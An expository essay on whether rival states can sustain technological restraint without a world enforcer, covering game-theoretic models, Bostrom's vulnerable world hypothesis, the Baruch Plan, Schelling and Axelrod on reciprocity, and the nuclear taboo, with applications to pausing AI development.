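# Technological restraint among rival states without a world enforcer

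## What restraint without an enforcer means, and how to judge whether it held

Technological restraint among rival states is when competing governments leave a technology undeveloped, unused or unshared. They may sign treaties to do so, but no world government enforces those treaties, and a state that changes its mind can withdraw or cheat. Even so, most states able to make nuclear weapons have not made them, no state has fortified Antarctica, and nearly every country has given up the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Can rivals leave a technology unused for decades when nobody can force them to, and if so, what keeps them to it?

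People who study past cases of technological restraint disagree about what they show. Some hold that restraint lasts only where a dominant power enforces it. Others think that rivals can hold each other to it. Sceptics of both positions reply that the famous successes required little sacrifice, because few states much wanted what they gave up.

AI has revived the argument. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas returns to a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy saw no workable defence against the most dangerous coming technologies and called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should not develop them at all. Maas looks to history to examine whether anyone could relinquish advanced AI.

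### What counts as restraint

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, deploy or spread a technology that an actor could have and has some reason to want. A country without physicists is not showing restraint by lacking nuclear weapons, because it could not build them, and a landlocked country gives up little by renouncing submarines, because it has little use for them. Maas uses a stricter definition, in which restraint means holding back indefinitely and delay is a milder category, though his list of historical cases includes many delays.

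The forms of restraint differ in how much warning they give when they fail. A state that has never developed a weapon usually needs years to get one, so its rivals have time to notice. However, early laboratory work often looks like permitted research, since much of the equipment is dual use (it serves both permitted and forbidden ends). A state that already has the weapon but refrains from deploying it may be able to reverse itself in days, so its restraint depends mostly on fear of retaliation. Non-proliferation means that states with a technology keep it from others, often while improving their own stock. Postponement is meant to last only until a set date or condition, so a ten-year moratorium that expires on schedule has succeeded, even though a permanent ban that collapsed after the same period would have failed.

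Two related ideas are easy to confuse with restraint as meant here. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it, which a society could have and never use. Historical evidence is mostly of decisions, so the ability has to be inferred from them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects a narrower set of cases, in which an actor passed up substantial value out of concern for harms that would not directly affect that actor. A general who rejects a germ weapon because it might infect his own troops falls outside that definition but still shows restraint in the broader sense, and motives like his are probably more common among rival states.

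Restraint is decentralized when the parties maintain it through their own interests, norms, monitoring and retaliation, with no authority above them. Centralized restraint would need a world enforcer, meaning a body or dominant state that can detect breaches anywhere and stop them by force or overwhelming pressure. Nothing has ever fully met that description. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorize force, but each of its five permanent members can veto action against itself. A superpower that puts heavy pressure on its allies may come close to being an enforcer, but only for those allies.

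### Keeping options open

Some philosophers care so much about postponement because of option preservation, which means avoiding steps that nobody can undo so that later decision-makers can still choose. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes humanity's potential as the set of all futures that people could still bring about. Extinction shrinks that set to a single future in which humans make no more choices. A collapse without recovery, or a political system that nobody can escape, leaves a small set of poor futures.

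Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, derive from this the idea of a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before it does anything irreversible about it. In Ord's scheme, the reflection starts only once the risk of catastrophe is low, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice*. MacAskill described the period in 2018 interviews, collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with as little locked in as possible. His example of a reckless step was building obedient AI systems, telling them to work out what is right, and letting them do it. He wanted the systems to supply arguments and people to make the judgements, at least for a long time.

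The essay *How to make the future better* suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement in the solar system, because a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize the resources there and make its superiority permanent without fighting. Ord says that whether digital beings should one day succeed humans is also a choice to make slowly.

In the 2020 interview Ord advised his listeners not to spend their energy arguing against technological progress. He said that if one country held off, others might move ahead and produce a similar risk. He wanted better institutions, which would let countries accept burdens together that none of them would accept alone.

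How useful history is as a guide depends on how long the postponement must last. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that people in the field now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months, because they expect AI to speed up moral thinking along with everything else. He doubts this, because AI can help people learn facts faster, but their values change at a human pace. Modern treaties against particular technologies have lasted for decades, so they offer some guidance on a pause of five or thirty years but almost none on one of ten thousand.

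Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA quotes, disputes the claim that leaving decisions to our descendants is nearly always worthwhile. He argues that it helps only if careful, well-meaning people are in control later, and in that case most of the terrible outcomes will already have been avoided. The outcomes he fears come from things going wrong by accident before anyone gets to reflect. An option is therefore valuable in proportion to the chance that someone decent will be there to exercise it. Gloor grants that keeping options open still has some value. His objection mostly leaves intact the case for postponing irreversible steps, but it weakens the case for treating survival alone as enough.

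A pause might itself be irreversible. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment momentum drives AI progress, that a pause would break that momentum, and that the chance to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work) might never return. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear strange because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so good. Grace's view seems stronger, since even wolajacy expects chips to keep improving after investors leave, which would let a later generation try again at lower cost. But she assumes that generation would be free to try, which depends on who is keeping the pause in place.

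Postponing an irreversible step poses a dilemma. Everyone who could take the step must be stopped, since one holdout can take it on behalf of all. That seems to require a power nobody can resist, but such a power could itself close off the options that postponement is meant to keep open. MacAskill calls part of this dilemma the "lock-in paradox", meaning that some institutions have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, that central powers strong enough to secure a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, risk producing the frozen values that MacAskill wants to avoid. The dilemma is much weaker if rivals can restrain one another without such a power, which is why the historical record matters to this debate.

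### Two games

Game theory gives the standard reason for thinking they cannot. Suppose two states have each promised to leave a technology alone. Without seeing the other's choice, each must decide whether to comply or to breach (to do what the agreement forbids, secretly or openly). The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first state. The second state's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

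| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| The first state breaches, the second complies | 5 | 2 |
| Both comply | 3 | 3 |
| Both breach and race | 1 | 1 |
| The first state complies, the second breaches | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, breaching is better whatever the other state does. If the other complies, a breach brings 5 instead of 3. If the other breaches, it brings 1 instead of 0. Both states reason this way and end with 1 each, although each would have had 3 if both had complied. Trust does not help, because a state gains most from breaching when it is certain that its rival will comply.

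Changing one payoff produces the assurance game. Cheating on an honest partner is now worth 2, less than the 3 from mutual compliance. This might be because the technology endangers its owner too, or because a breach loses more in trade and alliances than it gains. Each state now prefers to comply if the other does and to race if the other races, so both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If the other state complies with probability *p*, complying is worth 3*p* on average and breaching is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so complying is better once *p* exceeds one half. If cheating is worth 2.5, the threshold rises to two thirds. Two states that would both be content to comply can therefore still end up racing because they suspect each other.

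Monitoring can move states from the first situation towards the second without changing what they want. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each side has a probability *q* of discovering the other's breach early enough to start racing too, which leaves both with 1. Cheating on a compliant partner then has an expected payoff of 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*, which is below 3 when *q* is more than one half. At *q* = 0.75 it is 2, as in the assurance game, and the cheated state's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.75. With these payoffs, a state does better to comply if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the other will. This analysis covers a single round; if the states meet repeatedly, the threat of future retaliation gives them a further reason to comply.

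The numbers are illustrative, and no one can infer a government's real payoffs from its behaviour. Racing in particular is weak evidence of which game a government is in, because it occurs in both. Ord speaks of prisoner's dilemmas between nations, but the situation he describes, in which all would pay for security if everyone else did, fits the assurance game at least as well. The same ambiguity exists among AI companies, although they, unlike states, have governments above them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that even if every company agreed that slowing down would be safer, none would want to go first. Rodriguez also notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework let the company relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A firm could write that clause because it would cheat on a slowdown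 or only because it fears that others would.

### Judging a case

Six questions help to tell real restraint from its look-alikes.

- Did a state that was able to build the thing want it? Budgets, test programmes and requests from the armed forces are better evidence than speeches. If no capable state wanted it, neither game describes the case and the treaty had nothing to hold back.
- How long did the restraint last, and through what? Twenty years that include a war or a serious crisis count for more than twenty quiet ones.
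- Who breached it? Cheating by a founding great power does more damage to the claim that rivals can bind each other than cheating by a small state that never liked the deal.
- How soon did the others find out? The detection lag is the time between the start of a breach and its discovery. What matters is how it compares with the time needed for a breakout, a dash from permitted activity to the forbidden capability.
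- What followed? The others might punish the breach, copy it or carry on complying. If they carried on, something besides fear of the cheat's example was probably holding them.
- Who did the enforcing? This is the hardest to answer, because a superpower can press an ally in private, and the ally will usually present the result as its own choice.

Five cases follow. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapon and has no inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 keeps a continent free of military bases and sets aside disputes over who owns it. Countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which used trade restrictions and money to bring in reluctant states. Nuclear nonproliferation, centred on the treaty of 1968, depends on most states forgoing a weapon that a few keep. The last case is the limits that great powers have put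 on their own arsenals, above all those agreed between Washington and Moscow.

The evidence on restraint is lopsided. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built get less attention than weapons that exist. His examples include the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, which was never built. He adds that later observers tend to assume an abandoned weapon could never have worked, even when the people involved dropped it because of its risks or a treaty.

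That warning is fair, but the record is also biased in the other direction, because a secret programme that no one has discovered counts as a success. Many of the cases in Verfassungsblog also concern one government deciding about its own projects. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network, and the Tokugawa shogunate, which Maas credits with a 250-year firearms ban, had soldiers and officials to enforce it. Such cases show that states do not inevitably adopt useful technologies, but they are weak evidence about rivals with nobody above them. Maas concludes that the record, though imperfect, is better than rational self-interest would predict. His list cannot settle that, because he gathered instances of restraint without counting the times states faced the same choice and went ahead.

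## The view that only a world enforcer can hold restraint in place

The best-known argument for central enforcement starts from the worry that a single failure of restraint could ruin everyone, however often states have held back before. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

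In his main example, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Keeping the imagined method secret would fail because other physicists would discover it too, and no government could remove glass and metal from the world. Among billions of people, a few hundred would be willing to destroy a city.

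### Bostrom's argument

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- States cannot watch and stop people within their borders reliably enough to prevent almost every serious crime.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
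- Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a technology could cause devastation.

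| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people go ahead | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | More caution by whoever goes first |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
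| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance |

Rival states mostly face what Bostrom calls a type-2a vulnerability, in which a technology gives powerful actors both the means and the incentive to cause devastation. That devastation could come from a reckless gamble as well as an attack. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what they would have done if their calculations had left a 1% risk that only ten more years of study could resolve. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

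He considers four ways out. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe, though slowing particular lines of research can buy time. Changing people's motives would do little about type 1, because a few people who didn't change could still cause a catastrophe, but it could help much more with type 2a if rival powers came to feel about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Intensive surveillance could stop individuals, but not the governments that run it, and he concedes that stronger control at home might make conflict between states worse. The fourth option is global governance, in which a body with enough power could order every state to dismantle its weapons, send in inspectors, and perhaps keep an arsenal of its own in case a state tried to rearm.

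He cites the Cold War as evidence that states will not manage this alone. Both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He adds that agreements take years to negotiate, while a new danger might give much less warning, so the capacity to respond may have to exist beforehand.

Bostrom writes that fundamental changes in policing and governance "may be the only way to achieve a general ability to stabilize our civilization". The word "general" limits the claim, since he accepts that narrower measures, such as monitoring biology laboratories, could deal with particular dangers. He also mentions in a note that countries successfully addressed ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol. His argument is therefore strongest as a case for insurance against unknown inventions, and it does not show that any particular technology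 needs a world enforcer.

Bostrom calls a world that has solved its coordination problems a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states.

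Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture seems to make restraint without an enforcer even less promising. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively stop. The conjecture covers the whole future, so a ban that has lasted fifty years is only weak evidence against it. If it is true, restraint can only delay a technology. Delay may still be valuable because, as Sandberg points out, defences could arrive first.

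The conjecture supports central enforcement less than it appears to, because an enforcer could avoid the predicted outcome only by suppressing a line of research everywhere and forever. None of the past bans in Sandberg's survey was completely effective. Bans could work where the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where a single authority made and enforced the decision. Only the last condition favours an enforcer.

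### The weakest link

Much of this pessimism rests on simple arithmetic. Bostrom notes that when actors each have an independent chance of doing something, the probability that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose nine states could build a forbidden technology, each has a 1% chance of breaching in any year, and one breach ends the restraint. All nine must comply every year for fifty years, so the probability that the restraint lasts that long is 0.99^450, or about 1%. With two states it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For restraint among nine states to have a 90% chance of lasting fifty years, each state's yearly risk of breaching would have to be about 1 in 4,300.

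This assumes that states' chances of breaching are independent, but they are linked because the states face the same technology and watch one another. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be useless, in which case no state ever breaches, or tempting, in which case each state has a 2% chance of breaching each year. A state's risk in the first year still averages 1%, but the probability that nine states go fifty years without a breach is now about 50%. Almost all of that 50% comes from the case in which the technology is useless, so such a success would owe little to restraint.

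The risk need not stay constant either. If it starts at 1% and halves each decade as states get used to complying, the chance that all nine states maintain restraint rises to about 17%. If the technology becomes cheaper and more states become able to build it, that chance falls below the 1% calculated for a constant risk.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that one breach ends restraint. If the other states discover and reverse nine in ten breaches, the chance that restraint lasts fifty years rises from 1% to about 64%. Whether they can do this depends on the technology. After one country builds a nuclear weapon, the others can still decline to build their own, and Bostrom counted only nine states with such weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima. A pathogen that kills billions after a single release would leave nobody time to respond. The calculation is therefore a good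 argument for a world enforcer only where a breach is quick, hard to see and impossible to undo.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have once seriously discussed creating an enforcer for a major weapon. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Its twelve members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. The United States, then the only nuclear power, had about half a dozen bombs that summer, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) by Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation.

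The American proposal grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection would not be enough, because a country could use its civilian plants to make weapons. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and operate every dangerous facility. Countries would keep only safer activities, under licence. Goldschmidt calls this the embryo of a world government.

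The United States would have handed over its knowledge first, then its plants and nuclear material, and its finished weapons last. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the planners also wanted to spread the Authority's facilities among several countries, so that rivals would be balanced, with none far ahead, if the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He opened by offering the delegates "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. His plan also returned most mining and refining to private companies and required a survey of Soviet resources first. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the result as a hidden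 American veto. Washington would have learned Soviet secrets early while giving up little, and could have walked away partway through.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Since Gromyko offered no international inspection, the United States would have had to disarm on trust.

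The Soviet position shifted in November 1946, when Stalin approved his foreign minister's suggestion of permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, as documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show. Baruch still pressed for a vote on his own plan. On 30 December the Commission adopted the plan's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little practical effect, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

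Gromyko made a fuller offer in June 1947. Under it, countries would run their own nuclear industries, and international inspectors would visit them periodically, investigate suspicions and recommend action to the Security Council. Goldschmidt considers the plan a close forerunner of the 1968 nonproliferation treaty. The other delegations did not accept Gromyko's offer, and in May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

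Neither government was willing to go first. Carnegie Endowment (2005) says Stalin refused because he would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty that might have preserved America's lead, and adds that Truman and Baruch would not compromise either. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor began working six days before the Commission's vote. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko as saying decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

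Goldschmidt stresses a military problem that goodwill alone would not have solved. The United States relied on its bombs to offset the Soviet army in Europe, so it wanted to inspect the Soviet Union before giving them up. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone before it let anyone in, because it relied on secrecy to protect its bases and factories from American bombers. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also expose a state to attack.

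It is less clear whether a better plan could have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", since the two powers had conflicting interests around the world and by mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating only for propaganda. They also caution that this is a single case. Goldschmidt thinks a treaty like Gromyko's second proposal might have slowed or prevented the arms race if everyone had accepted it while the American stockpile was still too small to hide. That is hard to reconcile with Gromyko's own view of Stalin.

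The episode shows how hard it is to create an enforcer, though it offers little evidence of how well one would have worked. A world war had just ended, one country had a monopoly on the weapon, and most of the Commission supported the plan, yet the one rival whose consent mattered could still refuse. The proposed enforcer would also have been weaker than Baruch's language suggested. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that removing the veto was probably strategically worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. Other states would have had to carry out that threat whatever the voting rules were.

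### Objections and replies

Rivals might fight over the creation of an enforcer. Bostrom warns of this risk if one nation tries to create a singleton by force while its opponents still have significant power. He suggests support for one could instead grow gradually, or follow a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations followed the world wars. Alternatively, a country with a decisive technological lead could stop others from catching up. In his later paper, he says a sufficiently dominant superpower would be enough to deal with the dangers he describes, whether or not its rule was legitimate.

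These replies show how an enforcer could arise, but not how to get one safely. The Soviet Union made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations, so even after a world war, states created a body that could not coerce its strongest members. The prospect of a decisive lead gives every rival a reason to race for it, or to attack before another state gains it.

A world enforcer might fall into the wrong hands or make a permanent mistake. Bostrom writes that "all the eggs are in one basket." When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous system, competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A world enforcer would have no competitors, and surveillance might let it suppress internal opposition indefinitely.

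The weakest-link calculation also applies to an enforcer. If an enforcer has a 1% chance each year of being irreversibly captured, it has about a 60% chance of avoiding capture for fifty years. That is far better than the 1% for nine independent states, although the two failures are different in kind. Over 500 years, the enforcer's chance falls below 1%. On these numbers, an enforcer might protect a postponement of a few decades, but it would be poorly suited to protecting MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection.

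Bostrom replies that good design could reduce the danger of capture. In what he calls "structured transparency", a surveillance system works only when several independent parties give permission, and officials see only the information they need. He leaves open how likely this is in practice. Requiring permission from several parties also brings back the dispute over Baruch's plan. Any party that can stop the enforcer from acting can protect a cheat, but if no party can stop it, nobody can restrain a faction that has captured it. Requiring a large majority would reduce the problem, but a great power in the minority might choose to fight.

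A monopoly of force could also eliminate more options than it preserves. Bostrom acknowledges that if a world government fell to a sufficiently harmful ideology, it "could be game over for political progress". He weighs this risk against the devastation an enforcer might prevent, and argues that a system planned in calm times may be less oppressive than one built in a panic.

The comparison depends on how bad the devastation would be. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity, his minimum, would take a larger share of the world's population than both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. Yet the survivors could probably rebuild and choose differently, unlike people under a permanent tyranny. If the aim is to preserve options, the case for an enforcer is therefore much stronger against a technology that could cause extinction than against one that could cause a terrible but recoverable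 disaster.

Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, creating an enforcer would mean accepting its risks to avert a danger that may never come. Bostrom answers that waiting for proof could leave no time to prepare. He proposes developing the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance without fully using it, but admits that this too could make oppression more likely.

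Bostrom's own definitions allow for a different solution. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition requires a reliable way to coordinate, and he counts a self-enforcing moral code that spreads across the world as a possible singleton. Its followers would treat one another better than they treated outsiders, which would give outsiders a reason to adopt it. The code would not need a central government, but its followers would have to be able to tell who was keeping to it and penalize those who broke it.

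## The view that rivals can restrain one another

Rivals can punish a breach without any authority above them by resuming whatever they had agreed to forgo. Schelling (2005) made this case in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, when most people pictured arms control as a detailed treaty leading to total disarmament. He thought it could be much less formal. In his view, the main sanction behind any arms agreement is that each side expects that if it stops abstaining, the other will too.

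### Reciprocity between enemies

Schelling's example was nuclear testing. By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had gone for some time without known tests, although they had signed no agreement and could not inspect each other. He thought each would probably resume if the other did. The threat of a response in kind did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming tests in September 1961, and the United States followed within two weeks, as he had expected.

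Schelling thought such arrangements could work without trust. He compared them to the way ancient despots exchanged hostages with rulers they hated. A state that fears a surprise attack is more likely to strike first, so even enemies share an interest in making each other feel secure. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin developed the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) quotes the book's aims, which were to avoid a war neither side wants, reduce the costs and risks of arms competition, and limit the violence if war came. The two men thought arms control and military strategy should have much the same aims.

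An unwritten limit has to be simple enough for both sides to recognize. Schelling argued that enemies at war could settle on using no nuclear weapons far more easily than on a maximum size or a list of permitted targets. This favours total bans over partial ones, but he also saw a danger in limiting both sides to very few weapons, because a little cheating would then bring a large advantage.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, studied reciprocity with a computer tournament. He invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as in the one-shot game described earlier. The simplest program, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won again in a larger second tournament, whose entrants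 all knew the result of the first. Tit for Tat never outscores the opponent it is playing, but it did well overall because it got other programs to cooperate. Axelrod had expected programs to do best if they were slow to retaliate, but found that they did better if they retaliated promptly and then forgave.

He saw the same pattern in the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers often disobeyed orders and left the enemy's ration wagons alone so that the enemy would spare theirs. The restraint lasted because the same small units faced each other for long periods, so a unit that broke the understanding could expect retaliation. The trenches are an unusually favourable case, however, because soldiers know at once when someone shells their supplies, while a government may need years to discover a secret laboratory.

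Reciprocity also depends on the two sides not knowing which round will be the last. If they know, nothing deters a breach in that round. They then have no reason to comply in the round before it, and the same reasoning carries back to the first. Axelrod adds that an arms agreement can be stable only if the parties detect violations before they grow too large for retaliation to deter.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

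A short calculation shows how soon that must be. Let *T* be a state's payoff in each round when it breaches while the other complies, *R* its payoff when both comply, and *P* its payoff when both race. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90% as much as the same payoff now, and one in the round after that for 81%. A government that is impatient, or doubts the relationship will last, has a lower δ.

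Suppose a breach goes unseen for *k* rounds and both states race forever afterwards. A state that always complies receives *R* in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaches receives *T* for *k* rounds and *P* from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good if R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k. Rearranged, the condition for restraint is

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

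The top of the fraction is what a state gains in each round by cheating undetected, and the bottom is what it loses in each round once the others find out. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is one half. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, restraint holds with a lag of six rounds but not seven. If the payoff from a breach is 9 instead of 5, the fraction rises to three quarters and restraint holds only with a lag of at most two rounds.

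| Situation | T | R | P | δ | Longest lag restraint survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| More tempting technology | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 rounds |
| Less patient government | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 rounds |
| More patient government | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 13 rounds |
| Discovered cheat also suffers sanctions | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 8 rounds |
| Discovered cheat keeps a modest lead | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 rounds |
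| Discovered cheat keeps a large lead | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | None |

In the last three rows, *P* is what the cheat gets after discovery. If a breach wins a lead that the other state cannot close, the threat of punishment no longer deters the cheat, which stays ahead even if the other state starts racing as soon as it finds out. Once the cheat can expect 3 or more in each round after discovery, it does at least as well in those rounds as it would have by complying. It has also collected the higher payoff before discovery, so no amount of patience makes compliance the better choice. A state that could use its lead to disarm its rival would be in this position. Restraint then depends on finding the breach before the breakout is complete.

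Compliance can be worthwhile even when detection is uncertain. Suppose the lag varies because the other state has the same chance of discovering a breach in each round. In the basic case, a chance of one in nine is enough to make compliance worthwhile, even though the average breach lasts nine rounds, because possible early detection lowers the expected gain from cheating more than possible late detection raises it. If a breach yields 9, the chance has to be one in three. An inspectorate that misses most violations in any given year could therefore deter them, provided that a few years of cheating do not give the violator a decisive lead.

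Mistakes are a bigger problem for this theory. If each round carries a 5% chance that one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, and that side then races permanently, restraint has only about a 60% chance of lasting ten rounds. Tit for Tat is milder, but after one mistaken retaliation, two players using it keep punishing each other in turn. Forgiving some apparent breaches prevents this, but it also weakens the deterrent against real ones.

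### What institutions add

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions can help solve such problems even without the power to coerce anyone. They can settle in advance what counts as a violation, collect information on who is complying, and bring the same governments together repeatedly, so that a government that cheats damages its reputation in other dealings too. Keohane was answering the theory that cooperation in the world economy needs a dominant power. He accepted that American dominance after 1945 had helped to create many institutions, but argued that they could outlast it because keeping an institution going is easier than building one. His cases were trade, money and oil, mostly among countries that were also military allies, so they are weaker evidence about states that fear attack from each other.

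Information can restrain military rivals as well. Schelling imagined two states that each feel safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. If both know the true numbers, they can stop at a modest level, but if neither knows, each may keep building to be safe. He pointed out that the Soviet Union might want Americans to learn how few missiles it had, because an exaggerated estimate could set off an American build-up that the Soviets would have to match. The difficulty was proving the number without revealing where the missiles were, the same transparency-security trade-off that hampered the Baruch negotiations.

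Good monitoring can also become outdated. Between two conferences on a test ban, researchers identified a way to muffle underground explosions, and the ban looked harder to police than it had a year earlier. Schelling expected such surprises in every case. In the condition above, *k* can rise after the parties have signed, and a stable agreement may become unstable even though no government has changed its aims.

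The theory also does little to explain how states reach an agreement. The political scientist James Fearon made this objection in 1998, according to the class notes in Wikisum's *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*. Expecting a long relationship helps to sustain an agreement, but he argued that it may also make one harder to reach, because better terms will pay off for many years and each side has more reason to hold out for them. The dispute over the Baruch Plan was partly about such long-lasting terms.

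The historian James Cameron argues that American policymakers had to balance the interest they shared with Moscow against their promises to defend allies, and that the system ultimately depended on those promises. If he is right, reciprocity between the two superpowers relied partly on the protection that the United States gave its allies. That arrangement is more hierarchical than Axelrod's tournament of equal players, though still far from a world enforcer.

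### Taboos

States may also hold back because they think using a weapon is wrong, or because they know others do. Scholars call a shared standard of behaviour a norm, and a taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald used this idea to explain why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. She studied American decisions in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, and concluded that fear of retaliation could not explain all of them.

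A taboo and deterrence often predict the same behaviour, so the useful evidence comes from situations where their predictions differ. The best case is an enemy that cannot retaliate. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so deterrence alone does not explain well why the United States did not use its own. Private records also help, because officials restrained only by fear should dwell on what the enemy would do in return, whereas officials restrained by a taboo should talk about revulsion or not mention the option at all.

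American records suggest that both a moral taboo and practical limits discouraged the use of nuclear weapons. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They evidently felt constrained by it but did not share the moral belief behind it. Colin Powell, the senior American military officer during the Gulf War, recalled in his memoirs that his staff had studied nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. They found that seriously damaging a single division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of weapons, which gave commanders a practical reason not to use them, whatever their moral views.

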